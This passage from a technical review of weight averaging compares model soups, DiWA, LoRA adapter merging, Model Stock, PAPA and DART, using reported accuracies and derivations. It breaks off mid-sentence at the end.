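The ViT-G gain is the smallest, but it is measured against the strictest baseline. The run with the best held-out score reached 90.72% on the test images, and the soup reached 90.94%, a statistically significant difference. The run with the highest *test* score, which could not be chosen fairly without seeing the test results, reached 90.78%. So this soup beat both best of $N$ and its typical member, which plain averages of independent starts rarely do.

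Uniform soups were less reliable. The average of all 72 CLIP runs scored 79.97%, below the best run's 80.38%, because the search had produced some poor networks. A uniform soup beat the best run only when all the members were accurate, as with ALIGN. But on five collections of unusual images, including sketches and photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the uniform CLIP soup did best, scoring 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for the greedy soup and 47.8% for the best run.

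An ensemble could still do better on ordinary images. A greedily chosen ensemble of CLIP networks reached 81.90% accuracy, compared with 81.03% for the greedy soup. For ViT-G, the results were nearly the same, with 90.93% for the ensemble and 90.94% for the soup.

Ramé and colleagues tested their method, DiWA, on data unlike the training data. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has five image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, clip art and paintings. A network trains on all but one of the domains and then classifies images from the one left out. For each test, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 in 20 separate runs with slightly different settings, and they repeated the experiment with three splits of the data. In the version below, all the runs also started from the same output layer, which had been trained on the task while the rest of the network stayed fixed.

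| Method | Runs | Mean accuracy over five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 20 | 65.6% |
| Best run, with its own checkpoints averaged | 20 | 67.1% |
| Ensemble | 20 | 67.2% |
| Greedy weight average | 20 | 67.5% |
| Uniform weight average | 20 | 67.6% |
| Uniform weight average | 60 | 68.0% |

Averaging across runs beat the best of 20 runs by two points, but averaging checkpoints within one run gained a point and a half. The remaining half point better measures what separate fine-tuning runs add. The average of 60 runs combined all three data splits, so those runs also differed more in their training data.

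DiWA failed when the settings varied too widely or when each run began with its own output layer. In those cases, the average was sometimes worse than the individual networks. Although small, a new random output layer affects every gradient that reaches the pretrained layers.

Later tests suggest that a large search isn't always necessary. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, averaged two public CLIP networks that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two networks scored 78.20% and 78.40%, and the averaged network scored 78.97%. That improvement is close to the greedy soup's gain from 72 runs, but one pair isn't enough to tell how often two runs are enough.

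### Why distance helps, up to a point

The quadratic picture of the loss explains why more varied runs can average better. If two runs $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ lie in a region where the loss is quadratic with Hessian $H$, their average improves on their mean loss by exactly

$$\tfrac18(\theta_1-\theta_2)^\top H(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

The gain from averaging two runs increases with the distance between them in directions where the loss curves. Suppose fine-tuning moved each run the same distance $L$ from the pretrained weights, and the two moves form an angle $\phi$. The squared distance between the runs is then $2L^2(1-\cos\phi)$, which grows with the angle.

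Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in pairs of CLIP runs. The averaged model's gain over the two runs' mean accuracy grew with the angle between their moves from the starting point, and varying the learning rate, the seed or the image distortions could increase that angle. In another test, they trained runs across a range of values for one setting and averaged only the two at the ends. In most of their searches, this average beat every individual run in the range.

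How well weight averaging works depends on the learning rate. At low rates, weight averages and ensembles of two runs scored about the same, but neither scored well. Weight averages scored best at moderate rates. At high rates, ensembles did better than weight averages, and some pairs of runs had a barrier between them.

Wortsman and colleagues also derived a formula for when a two-member soup should match an ensemble of the same networks. For shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the difference between their losses is approximately

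$$\mathcal L_{\text{soup}}-\mathcal L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal L_{\text{soup}}}{d\lambda^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\operatorname{Var}_Y\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two networks' logits, $\beta$ rescales the logits to calibrate the soup, and $Y$ is a class drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities. Upward curvature of the loss along the line between the networks favours the soup, while disagreement between the networks favours the ensemble. Disagreement matters little for inputs on which the soup gives one class a probability close to 1. The formula tracked the measured differences well when the highest learning rate, at which the networks had moved far from their common start, was excluded.

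### Runs that differ only in the seed

A hyperparameter search varies much more than the seed. Recent experiments that repeated one recipe and changed only the seed have found smaller and less consistent gains from averaging.

Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned Laya, a language model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions. They made four runs with a plain recipe and three with a recipe that also renamed some of the answer options during training. They then averaged the runs within each recipe and tested them on 743 questions.

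| Recipe | Seeds averaged | Mean accuracy of the averages | Gain over members' mean (95% interval) | Best single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 92.5% | +0.4 points (−0.2 to +0.9) | 92.6% |
| Plain | 3 | 93.0% | +0.8 points (0.0 to +1.6) | 92.6% |
| Plain | 4 | 92.5% | +0.3 points (−0.6 to +1.3) | 92.6% |
| Renamed options | 2 | 93.7% | +1.1 points (+0.6 to +1.7) | 93.0% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that averaging seeds neither hurts nor measurably helps. This fits the plain recipe's pairs and its four-seed average, but the second recipe shows a clear gain over the typical member, and its pairs beat the best single run on average. The result for three plain seeds is borderline, and since it comes from the same four networks as the other plain results, the rise from two seeds to three and the fall at four are probably noise. The intervals account only for the choice of test questions,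 so another four seeds could give a different result.

Averaging did change individual answers. Two plain runs gave different answers to 9.5% of the questions in a larger test set, while an average of two runs differed from each of those runs on only 5.2%. Averaging can therefore resolve some disagreements between seeds without improving overall accuracy.

A September 2026 experiment on video gave worse results. In *Temporal Self-Distillation*, Venkatraman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a video-language model with 8 billion weights to keep count of objects that appear, disappear and move. They left the original weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, which adds a small correction to each of many weight matrices. In one set of runs, they always asked the model which coloured balls were visible and how many there were. In another set, they alternated this question with shorter ones about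 what had changed.

| Runs combined | Scale of the averaged correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 34.83% |
| Best run with the first set of questions | – | 36.88% |
| Five seeds, plain average | – | 34.65% |
| Five seeds, corrections averaged | 1.0 | 35.66% |
| Five seeds, corrections averaged | 1.5 | 36.08% |
| Two runs with different questions | 1.0 | 36.62% |
| Two runs with different questions | 1.3 | 37.44% |

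The plain average of five seeds lost everything that training had gained. The way adapters store their corrections may explain this. LoRA represents each correction as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and training usually starts from a random $A$. If one averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, the result is

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}B_iA_j .$$

Averaging the $A_i$ and $B_i$ matrices separately across five runs gives each run's own correction $B_iA_i$ a weight of 1/25 instead of 1/5, and the other 20 products combine matrices that never trained together. This is a smaller version of the problem with independent starts. Averaging the products $B_iA_i$ avoids this and did better, but still scored a point below the best single run.

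That baseline is hard to beat because it is the best run, not a typical one. Each score also has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of questions. With the alternating questions, five combined seeds scored 36.14%, almost the same as the 36.11% of a single run. The evidence that averaging seeds didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

The average of the two differently trained runs beat the better run only after Venkatraman and colleagues multiplied the averaged correction by 1.3, a scale they chose using separate synthetic clips. At the ordinary scale of 1.0, the average scored 0.26 points below the better run. The pattern was the same for a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose two runs scored 36.27% and 36.23%. Their average scored 36.55% at a scale of 1.3 but 35.34% at 1.0. A fair comparison would also enlarge the better run's correction, which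 might improve its score too.

Ensembling improves how well stated probabilities match how often predictions are right. Wortsman and colleagues tested 20 CLIP networks that differed only in the seed and found that averaging their weights did not have the same effect.

### Shared error and individual error

Repeating a recipe with new seeds leaves the recipe's own mistakes in place. Suppose the error of each run is the sum of a part common to all runs from the pretrained network, a part due to its recipe, and a part due to its seed. Suppose further that these parts are unrelated and cost 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02 on average. In the quadratic approximation, the expected excess losses are then:

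| Average | Common part | Recipe part | Seed part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.160 |
| Four seeds of one recipe | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.145 |
| Four different recipes | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.115 |

When all the runs use one recipe, they share its error, so averaging can't reduce it. Using four recipes turns this into an individual error, which averaging reduces along with the others. The calculation assumes that the recipes are equally good on average. Someone who has already found an excellent recipe may do better to repeat it than to mix in poor ones.

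DiWA provides some evidence that mixing training objectives helps. On paintings and drawings from one of the five datasets, uniform averages of 20 runs trained with the same objective scored 67.3%, 67.8% or 67.7%, depending on which of three objectives the runs used. When Ramé and colleagues averaged runs from all three objectives, the score was 68.4%. The standard deviations over data splits were 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the difference is only suggestive.

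In the Laya experiments, Khan and colleagues also trained four specialists, each with one extra kind of training example, such as long texts or texts containing misleading instructions. On the general questions, the specialists scored between 0.7 points below and 1.1 points above a plain run, and 0.4 points above it on average. Averaging the specialists' weights produced a model that scored 1.7 points above a plain run (interval 0.3 to 3.4). This model beat the specialists' mean score by 1.3 points, while the model made by averaging four plain runs with different seeds beat those runs' mean score by only 0.3.

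If that difference is real, greater distance in weight space doesn't explain it. The weight changes from fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.42 between seeds of one recipe and 0.41 between recipes. Khan and colleagues estimated that only about 3% of the squared difference between a specialist and a plain run came from the recipe, and the rest was seed noise. The effect of that 3% on the network's behaviour may matter more than its size.

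However, the average combined the specialists' skills poorly, keeping 52% of what they had gained on their own kinds of question. Two joint runs, each trained on all the examples, achieved 120% and 116% of those gains, so they outdid the specialists. Their general accuracy was 0.3 and 0.9 points above the plain run's, not clearly different from the average's 1.7. Anyone who has all the data can do one joint run instead of four separate runs.

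In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 261 models to predict brain activity in people watching films, then averaged the models' predictions rather than their weights. Changing only the seed added little useful diversity, and so did changing the adapter's size or training on different subsets of the data. Changing the pretrained network or the kind of output module made the models' errors much less alike.

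An ensemble can cancel few errors if its runs make nearly the same mistakes, no matter how many runs it includes. But the models with the most unusual errors tended to be less accurate. Across 2,000 random groups of 20 models, mean accuracy alone explained 23% of the variation in the ensembles' scores and error correlation alone explained 5%, but together they explained 97%. Weight averaging has fewer sources of diversity than these ensembles because it can't combine networks with different architectures.

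### How far to move from the shared start

If the fine-tuned copies have weights $\theta_0+u_1,\dots,\theta_0+u_N$, where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, their average is $\theta_0$ plus the mean of the updates $u_i$. Averaging therefore preserves the pretrained weights, which is why fine-tuned copies largely avoid the collapse that ruins averages of independent starts. In Laya, fine-tuning changed the weights by only 0.44% of their total length.

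Averaging does shrink the updates themselves. At a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.42, the mean of two updates is 84% as long as either one, and the mean of four is 75% as long. Whether to correct for this depends on what the updates contain.

Suppose each update has length one and consists of a useful part that all the runs share and an unrelated error. If the cosine similarity between updates is $c$, the useful part has squared length $c$ and each error has squared length $1-c$. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $\theta_0$ to the average then leaves an expected squared distance to the ideal weights of

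$$(1-t)^2c+t^2\,\frac{1-c}{N}.$$

The best choice is

$$t=\frac{Nc}{1+(N-1)c},$$

which is always less than one if the updates differ at all. For two runs with $c=0.42$, it is 0.59, so one should go only 59% of the way to the average. Dong-Hwan Jang and colleagues derived the same rule from the geometry of fine-tuned networks and apply it to each layer separately, in a method called Model Stock.

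In Buades and Lisani's test on the same two CLIP networks, Model Stock reached 79.67% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.97% for the plain average. On three sets of unusual images, mean accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.9%. The original pretrained network had scored 47.2% on those sets, better than the plain average and both fine-tuned networks. So the plain average had recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, and moving back toward the shared start recovered the rest.

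The video experiment needed the opposite correction, a scale above one, which is hard to explain if the differences between runs are all error. The runs may have learned different useful things, which averaging weakened. Or training may have stopped too close to the starting point, because Venkatraman and colleagues penalised the model for departing from its original predictions. In either case, the scale is another setting to choose on held-out data, and it should be tuned for the individual runs as well.

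### Soups of language models

Language models gained less than image classifiers in the original soup experiments. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two early language models, BERT and T5, 32 times on each of four text-classification tasks. The greedy soup of BERT models matched the best run on two tasks and beat it by 0.7 and 0.5 points on the others. The 0.7-point gain was on RTE, where it amounts to two more correct answers because the validation set has only 277 examples.

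Developers have since used averaging in the later stages of training large language models. For the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI further trained three copies of one pretrained model on 50 billion tokens of selected text, each in a different random order, and then averaged the three. The project's report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), reports that such averages are generally at least as good as the single runs.

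These runs had the same architecture, earlier training and mixture of text, so averaging them is much closer to a seed-only soup than to an average of independent starts. The same compute could instead go to one run on 150 billion tokens. The three shorter runs can proceed in parallel, which may be reason enough to prefer them even if the accuracy is the same.

### Fine-tuned copies that do not connect

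Loss can rise on the straight line between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined BERT models fine-tuned on three text-classification tasks. Within each task, the runs differed only in a seed that set the data order and the initial weights of the new output layer. The models fell into clusters. Loss stayed low on the line between most pairs of models in the same cluster, but rose between models from different clusters.

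The clusters corresponded to different ways of solving a task. One task was to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Checking whether the two contain the same words gives the right answer for many examples, but this shortcut fails for "the doctor called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the doctor". Models in one cluster tended to rely on shared words, while those in the other relied more on sentence structure. Both kinds performed similarly on ordinary test examples.

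Training longer didn't bring the clusters together. Some models near the edge of a cluster moved to the other one, but models near the centre became more firmly separated. Low loss between every pair of models doesn't guarantee a good average of three or more, because the loss can rise in the middle of the triangle that three models form.

A greedy soup gives some protection here because, unlike a uniform soup, it scores each proposed average before accepting it. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary validation data, so this check would often reveal a bad combination even when the individual models had similar scores.

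Researchers have also tried to predict which fine-tuned models will merge well. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of LoRA adapters on a 3-billion-weight language model, each to answer one factual question that the model had got wrong. They repeatedly merged each adapter with random groups of others and recorded how often the merged model still answered that adapter's question correctly.

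Adapters survived merging more often when the original model had given the right option almost as much probability as the wrong one it chose. Similarly, in a test with adapters for 81 language tasks, performance fell less after merging on tasks where the original model was already fairly accurate. In the factual test, the size of an adapter's correction did little to predict whether it survived merging (the rank correlation was only 0.10), although the adapters that merged worst in the 81-task test had unusually large corrections.

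An adapter's merging partners mattered less than one might expect. Adapters that had worked after every merge in the factual test kept working even when Rahamim and colleagues combined them with adapters that usually failed. Each adapter had learned different facts or a different task, so the results may not apply to repeated runs on one task. They still suggest checking how well the pretrained model already performs before fine-tuning it several times to average the runs.

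## Pulling several starts together during training

Unlike fine-tuned copies, networks with separate random starts have no common order of hidden units, but they can develop one if training repeatedly pulls them together. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues used this idea in PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA), and its final averages beat the best of the same number of independent runs. It is less clear how much the separate starts contribute to that gain.

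### How PAPA works

PAPA trains $p$ networks of the same architecture side by side:

1. Give each network its own random initial weights, its own data order, and its own settings for regularisation and for distorting the training images.
2. Train every network separately for ten steps.
3. Compute the mean $\bar\theta$ of all the networks' weights, and move each network 1% of the way toward it, so that $\theta_j$ becomes $0.99\,\theta_j+0.01\,\bar\theta$.
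4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends, weakening the pull in proportion to the learning rate.
5. Average the weights into one network.

The pull shrinks the networks' displacements from their mean but doesn't move the mean, because the displacements sum to zero. On CIFAR-100, an epoch has about 780 steps and therefore 78 pulls, so the pull alone would reduce the differences between networks to $0.99^{78}\approx0.46$ of their size each epoch, and to 2% after five epochs. Training keeps adding new differences, so the networks stay distinct, but their later differences probably depend little on their random initial weights.

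A short calculation shows why the pull has to weaken with the learning rate. Suppose that one network's gradient differs from the average gradient by a constant amount $g$. In ten steps at learning rate $\gamma$, the network moves away from the mean by $10\gamma g$. A pull of strength $0.01\,\gamma/\gamma_0$, where $\gamma_0$ is the initial learning rate, balances this at a displacement of

$$\frac{10\gamma g}{0.01\,\gamma/\gamma_0}=1000\,\gamma_0\,g ,$$

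which doesn't depend on $\gamma$. With a constant pull of 1%, the balance would be at $1000\,\gamma g$. The learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 during training, so the networks would end up nearly identical and averaging them would gain almost nothing.

Two variants exchange weights less often, which suits networks training on separate machines. PAPA-all replaces every network with the mean of all the networks every few epochs. PAPA-2 replaces each network with the mean of two randomly chosen ones. Both can use REPAIR, which restores the strength of the averaged network's signals.

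### Gains over the best independent run

These are test accuracies for ten networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet:

| Network | Data | Best independent run | PAPA | PAPA-all | PAPA-2 | Ensemble of independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 77.8% | 79.4% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 82.2% |
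| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.8% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 77.8% | 78.7% |

PAPA's average beat the best independent run in every row. It achieved less than half of the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100 and most of it on ImageNet, although the ImageNet result comes from a single group of three networks.

Coupling the networks during training makes them similar enough to average, but it also limits the gain by removing many of the differences that make an ensemble useful. An ensemble of the ten coupled ResNet-18 networks scored 82.2% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as their weight average and about two points below the ensemble of independently trained networks.

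PAPA helps less when the networks already share a pretrained start. In three fine-tuning experiments on CIFAR-100, its average scored 0.1 to 0.5 points above a greedy soup.

### What happens without the pull

Uncoupled networks average much worse, and adding more of them makes the result worse still. With varied image distortions, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues measured:

| Network | Data | Average of 3, uncoupled | Average of 5, uncoupled | Average of 10, uncoupled | Average of 10 with PAPA |
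|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 81.8% | 9.5% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 37.9% | 11.2% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 29.4% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 24.7% | 8.7% | 1.0% | 82.1% |

The uncoupled averages in this table already include activation matching and REPAIR. (The satellite-image average that scored 7.2 had no matching.) The matching procedure sorted the networks by accuracy and matched each new one to the average built so far. This may have made the collapse worse, since a network can't be matched usefully to an average that has already lost its features. A method that finds one consistent order for the whole group might do better. But the results fit the other evidence that matching works better for pairs than for larger groups.

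Even after matching, the hidden activations of two independent ResNet-18 networks had cosine similarities of only 0.31 to 0.49 in the four layers measured. For two PAPA networks, the similarities were 0.88 to 0.98.

### How much the separate starts matter

PAPA-all removes nearly all the differences between the starts early in training. On CIFAR-100, it first averages the networks after five epochs, and all of them then continue from the same weights, apart from small differences in REPAIR's rescaling. Their initial weights can affect the final result only through that first average.

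Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested the effect of separate starts by giving five ResNet-18 networks either different initial weights or the same ones:

| Method | Separate starts: mean member | Separate starts: final average | Common start: mean member | Common start: final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPA | 79.85% | 80.30% | 79.81% | 80.37% |
| PAPA-all | 80.21% | 80.52% | 79.96% | 80.32% |
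| PAPA-2 | 80.31% | 80.57% | 79.92% | 80.19% |
| No averaging during training | 79.35% | 9.26% | – | – |

With PAPA-all, training from separate starts raised the networks' average accuracy by 0.86 points over uncoupled training. With a common start, the gain was 0.61 points, about 70% as large. Individual networks ranged from 80.05% to 80.46% with separate starts and from 79.57% to 80.20% with a common one, so the ranges overlap. With PAPA-2, the two ranges come close but do not overlap, and with PAPA itself, the choice of starts made almost no difference.

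These ranges reflect the uncertainty poorly because each covers five networks from one coupled group. Measuring the effect well would require several separate groups. In the main experiments on the same network and data, the final average had a standard deviation of up to 0.3 points across three repetitions, so separate starts might add a few tenths of a point or nothing.

REPAIR seems to matter at least as much. Without it, the mean score of PAPA-all's members fell to 79.56%. Matching the networks' activations before each average lowered the score to 79.30%, slightly below uncoupled training.

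The timing of the contact between networks makes a much larger difference. In these experiments, the networks trained for 300 epochs but exchanged weights only during part of that time:

| Epochs with contact | PAPA, final average | PAPA-all, final average | PAPA-2, final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–75 | 79.28% | 79.80% | 79.50% |
| 0–150 | 80.20% | 80.99% | 81.17% |
| 0–300 | 80.30% | 80.52% | 80.57% |
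| 150–300 | 1.06% | 74.98% | 78.01% |
| 225–300 | 1.00% | 66.32% | 76.43% |

Pulling the networks together during the first quarter of training was enough for them to average well 225 epochs later. When the pulling began halfway through, PAPA's average was no better than guessing, partly because the learning rate had dropped by then, which weakened the pull. Starting PAPA-all late also harmed the networks themselves, because it replaced five working networks with a broken average and the low learning rate left them little chance to recover.

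PAPA-all and PAPA-2 gave their best final averages when the networks stopped being averaged together halfway through training. This may be because the first half gives the networks a common order of units and the second half lets them make different mistakes. For PAPA-all, stopping halfway amounts to training copies of one half-trained network separately and averaging them at the end. Frankle and colleagues had found that error barely rises along the straight line between the weights of such copies, so this part of PAPA's success doesn't depend on separate starts.

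The pull also has to be strong enough. A pull of 0.5% every ten steps gave a final average of 80.20%, while a pull of 0.1% gave 1.00%. Even the weaker pull would have removed the initial differences on its own, but training evidently drove the networks apart faster.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues suggest that averaging lets each network acquire features that the others have learned. As evidence, they cite the similar features of coupled networks and a jump of about ten points in accuracy immediately after PAPA-all averages them. The jump is weak evidence because accuracy falls again within the first steps after averaging, and because averaging checkpoints from a single run at a high learning rate can produce an even larger jump by cancelling noise.

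### Comparison with a single run on the same budget

For their long-run baseline, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues trained single networks for 3,000 epochs instead of 300, the same total as for ten coupled networks:

| Network, CIFAR-100 | Image distortions | One run, 3,000 epochs | PAPA, ten networks for 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | none of the varied ones | 74.15% | 76.04% |
| VGG-16 | varied | 77.44% | 79.36% |
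| ResNet-18 | none of the varied ones | 78.23% | 78.11% |
| ResNet-18 | varied | 79.88% | 82.06% |

PAPA did better in three of the four comparisons. The fourth, on the long ResNet-18 runs, was effectively a tie because those runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. PAPA-all scored 78.59% there.

However, the long run may be a weaker baseline than it looks. With varied distortions, it scored 79.88%, slightly below the best independent run's 80.2%, so the extra training did not help. A fairer comparison would be a single network trained for the best length, with its checkpoints averaged.

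A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests how strong that baseline could be. Checkpoint averaging raised the mean accuracy of single ResNet-18 runs from 79.35% to 80.77%, slightly above the 80.52% that PAPA-all reached with five networks, even though each single run lasted at most twice as long as usual. Combining the two methods gave 81.88%, so PAPA-all seems to improve accuracy beyond what checkpoint averaging achieves alone.

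The ImageNet gain also depends on the training recipe. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues note that earlier work reached about the same 78.4% with a single network trained for only 100 epochs, with batches of 2,048 images. PAPA trained three networks for 90 epochs each, with batches of 256. Nobody appears to have tested coupled networks with separate random starts at the scale of current language models, so the largest case covered here is three ResNet-50 networks.

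Jain, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *DART*, made a stricter comparison, though without separate starts. DART stands for Diversify-Aggregate-Repeat Training. On CIFAR-100 it works like this:

1. Train one network for 300 epochs, using three kinds of image distortion.
2. Make three copies and train each with a different kind of distortion, on a third of the usual number of examples per epoch.
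3. After 50 epochs, average the copies and replace each of them with the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until epoch 600.

Because each copy is trained on only a third of the examples, training all three takes about as much compute as one ordinary run. The baseline was a single network trained with all three distortions, using averaged checkpoints and the best of three training lengths. For a large residual network, WideResNet-28-10, DART raised accuracy from 85.57% to 86.46% on CIFAR-100 and from 97.69% to 97.96% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 gain is much larger than the standard deviations across five repetitions, which were 0.12 and 0.13 points.

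DART also works when every copy uses the same distortions. It beat the single run in all five settings tested this way, by 0.9 points on average. On ImageNet, the gain was only 0.41 points with one kind of distortion and 0.14 with several.

Jain and colleagues also showed that copies of one network can drift too far apart to average well. They trained a network for 50 epochs, then trained copies of it separately at a constant high learning rate and averaged them once. The longer the copies had trained separately, the worse the average was, and by epoch 500 its accuracy had fallen to about zero. Averaging the copies repeatedly during training prevents this drift.

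One theoretical explanation is based on a one-layer convolutional network. Each training image consists of a useful patch and a patch of random noise. If $m$ copies of the network pick up independent noise, averaging them makes a noise pattern take $m$ times as long to learn. The proof assumes this independence, which is doubtful when the copies train on the same images, since they can memorise the same accidental details.

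Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tried to reproduce DART with three ResNet-18 networks, but had to guess some of its settings. Their version scored 82.30% on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.59% for PAPA-all and 82.45% for PAPA. The standard deviations were 0.16 to 0.24 points, so the differences are too small to show which method is better.

### Training a whole line of networks

Wortsman and colleagues trained two networks from separate starts together, as the ends of a line of networks. For each batch of data, their method draws a random share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, forms the mixture $\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b$ of the two ends, and computes the gradient $g$ of the mixture's loss. It then updates $\theta_a$ with $\lambda g$ and $\theta_b$ with $(1-\lambda)g$. Only one network processes each batch, so training takes little more compute than a single run.

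The quadratic approximation shows how this differs from PAPA's pull. Let $M$ be the midpoint of the line and $D=\theta_a-\theta_b$ the difference between its ends. If the loss has Hessian $H$, its mean over the whole line is

$$\mathcal L(M)+\tfrac1{24}D^\top HD .$$

Minimising this brings the ends together in directions where the loss curves upward but leaves them apart where the loss is flat. PAPA pulls the networks together equally in every direction. Wortsman and colleagues also penalise the squared cosine similarity between the ends, to stop the line from becoming too short.

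On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, the midpoint again matched or beat ordinary training, as it had on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of two networks from near opposite ends performed nearly as well as an ensemble of two independent runs. The method also extends to more than two starts. A version that draws a separate share for each layer did at least as well as an average of the same number of checkpoints from one run.

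On ImageNet, the method needed more training to match an ordinary ResNet50. Networks on a line of ResNet50s were slightly less accurate after 100 epochs, but when both were trained for 200 epochs, they matched or beat the ordinary network.

Separate starts aren't essential here either. When Wortsman and colleagues gave both ends of the line the same initial weights, the distance and angle between the ends soon became almost the same as with separate starts. The variety among networks along the line therefore seems to come mostly from training and the similarity penalty.

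In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, a learned line scored 83.91% on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-28-10, while their single network trained with all three distortions scored 85.57%. Evidently, a good training recipe for one network can matter more than training a line.

### Fixing the order of units in advance

PAPA's networks have to exchange weights throughout training. An alternative is to build a common order of units into the architecture, so that separate runs never need to communicate. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* by freezing some of each unit's incoming weights at random values. The set of frozen weights differs from unit to unit but is the same in every run.

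In the two-unit network that computes $|x|$, the unit that learns the positive side in one run may learn the negative side in another. If every run freezes the first unit's hidden weight at 1, only the second unit can learn the negative side, so the units have the same roles in both runs.

Lim and colleagues tested fully connected networks on handwritten digits, ResNets eight times the usual width on CIFAR-10, and networks that classify papers in a citation graph. With some weights frozen, the loss barrier between separate runs was lower than for standard networks matched with *Git Re-Basin*'s method, and sometimes it vanished. A second design left all weights trainable but used an activation function that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix. This design reduced the barrier less than matching did.

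The frozen weights have to be large. In an example from Lim and colleagues, they have a standard deviation of 1, while the trained weights have one of about 0.03. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* explains why. Freezing some weights at zero formally removes the permutation symmetry, but a unit can often make up for the missing inputs by using others that carry similar information. Two units can still swap roles with little change in their trainable weights. When the frozen weights are large and differ between units, the trainable weights must change much more to cancel that difference before the units can swap. Weight decay discourages this, so the same units tend to end up with the same roles in every run.

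This works less well when the data vary in only a few directions, because the units' frozen weights then look alike as far as the data are concerned. Suppose a layer has $m$ units and its inputs vary in $k$ directions. If the frozen weights are random, the smallest gap between two units' frozen parts, as the inputs see them, is at least of order $\sqrt k\,m^{-2/k}$ times their standard deviation. The theory fits a small experiment with 64 units, which measured how far training accuracy fell at the midpoint between two runs:

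| Directions in the data | $\sqrt k\,m^{-2/k}$ | Accuracy lost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

Each accuracy figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the differences are large.

Frozen weights can also limit what the network can learn. If they dominate, each unit stays close to the random feature it began with. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* proves that such a network with one hidden layer can't approximate certain functions well. It also found that large frozen weights worked less reliably in ResNets than in fully connected networks.

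Li, Li and colleagues instead froze a random part of the ordinary initial weights (*Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity*, 2024). In fully connected networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, this raised the midpoint's accuracy from 59.4% to 84.8%. The two networks in each pair had identical initial weights and differed only in data order, so the experiment doesn't test separate starts. Freezing a larger share of the weights lowered the barrier further but eventually made the individual networks less accurate.

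Freezing weights can't help with networks that are already trained. Runs that share large frozen weights also aren't completely independent, because they keep some of the same initial weights throughout training.

### Why coupled networks might find better solutions

Statistical physicists couple networks for a different reason. Coupling may lead the networks to wide regions of good solutions. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) develops this argument using simple networks whose weights can take only a few values. The clearest case is a perceptron whose weights are each +1 or −1. Most of the weight settings that classify all the training examples correctly are isolated from one another, and algorithms rarely find them. A much smaller number lie in dense clusters, which algorithms can reach.

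To favour the clusters, the theory gives each solution $W$ a weight of

$$\mathcal N(W,d)^y ,$$

where $\mathcal N(W,d)$ is the number of other solutions at distance $d$ from it. If $y$ is a whole number, this counts the ways to place $y$ more networks, called replicas, on solutions at that distance. Choosing a random arrangement of a central solution and its replicas therefore favours centres that have many neighbours.

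Suppose a sparse group contains a million solutions with one neighbour each, and a dense group contains a thousand solutions with a thousand neighbours each. Without replicas, a random solution is a thousand times as likely to come from the sparse group. With one replica, the groups are equally likely, because each allows a million arrangements. With three replicas, the sparse group still allows a million arrangements, but the dense group allows $1000\times1000^3=10^{12}$, so it is a million times as likely.

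*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* turns this into training methods, one of which runs gradient descent on several replicas that attract one another. PAPA has much the same form. Ignoring momentum and the ten-step interval, its updates perform gradient descent on

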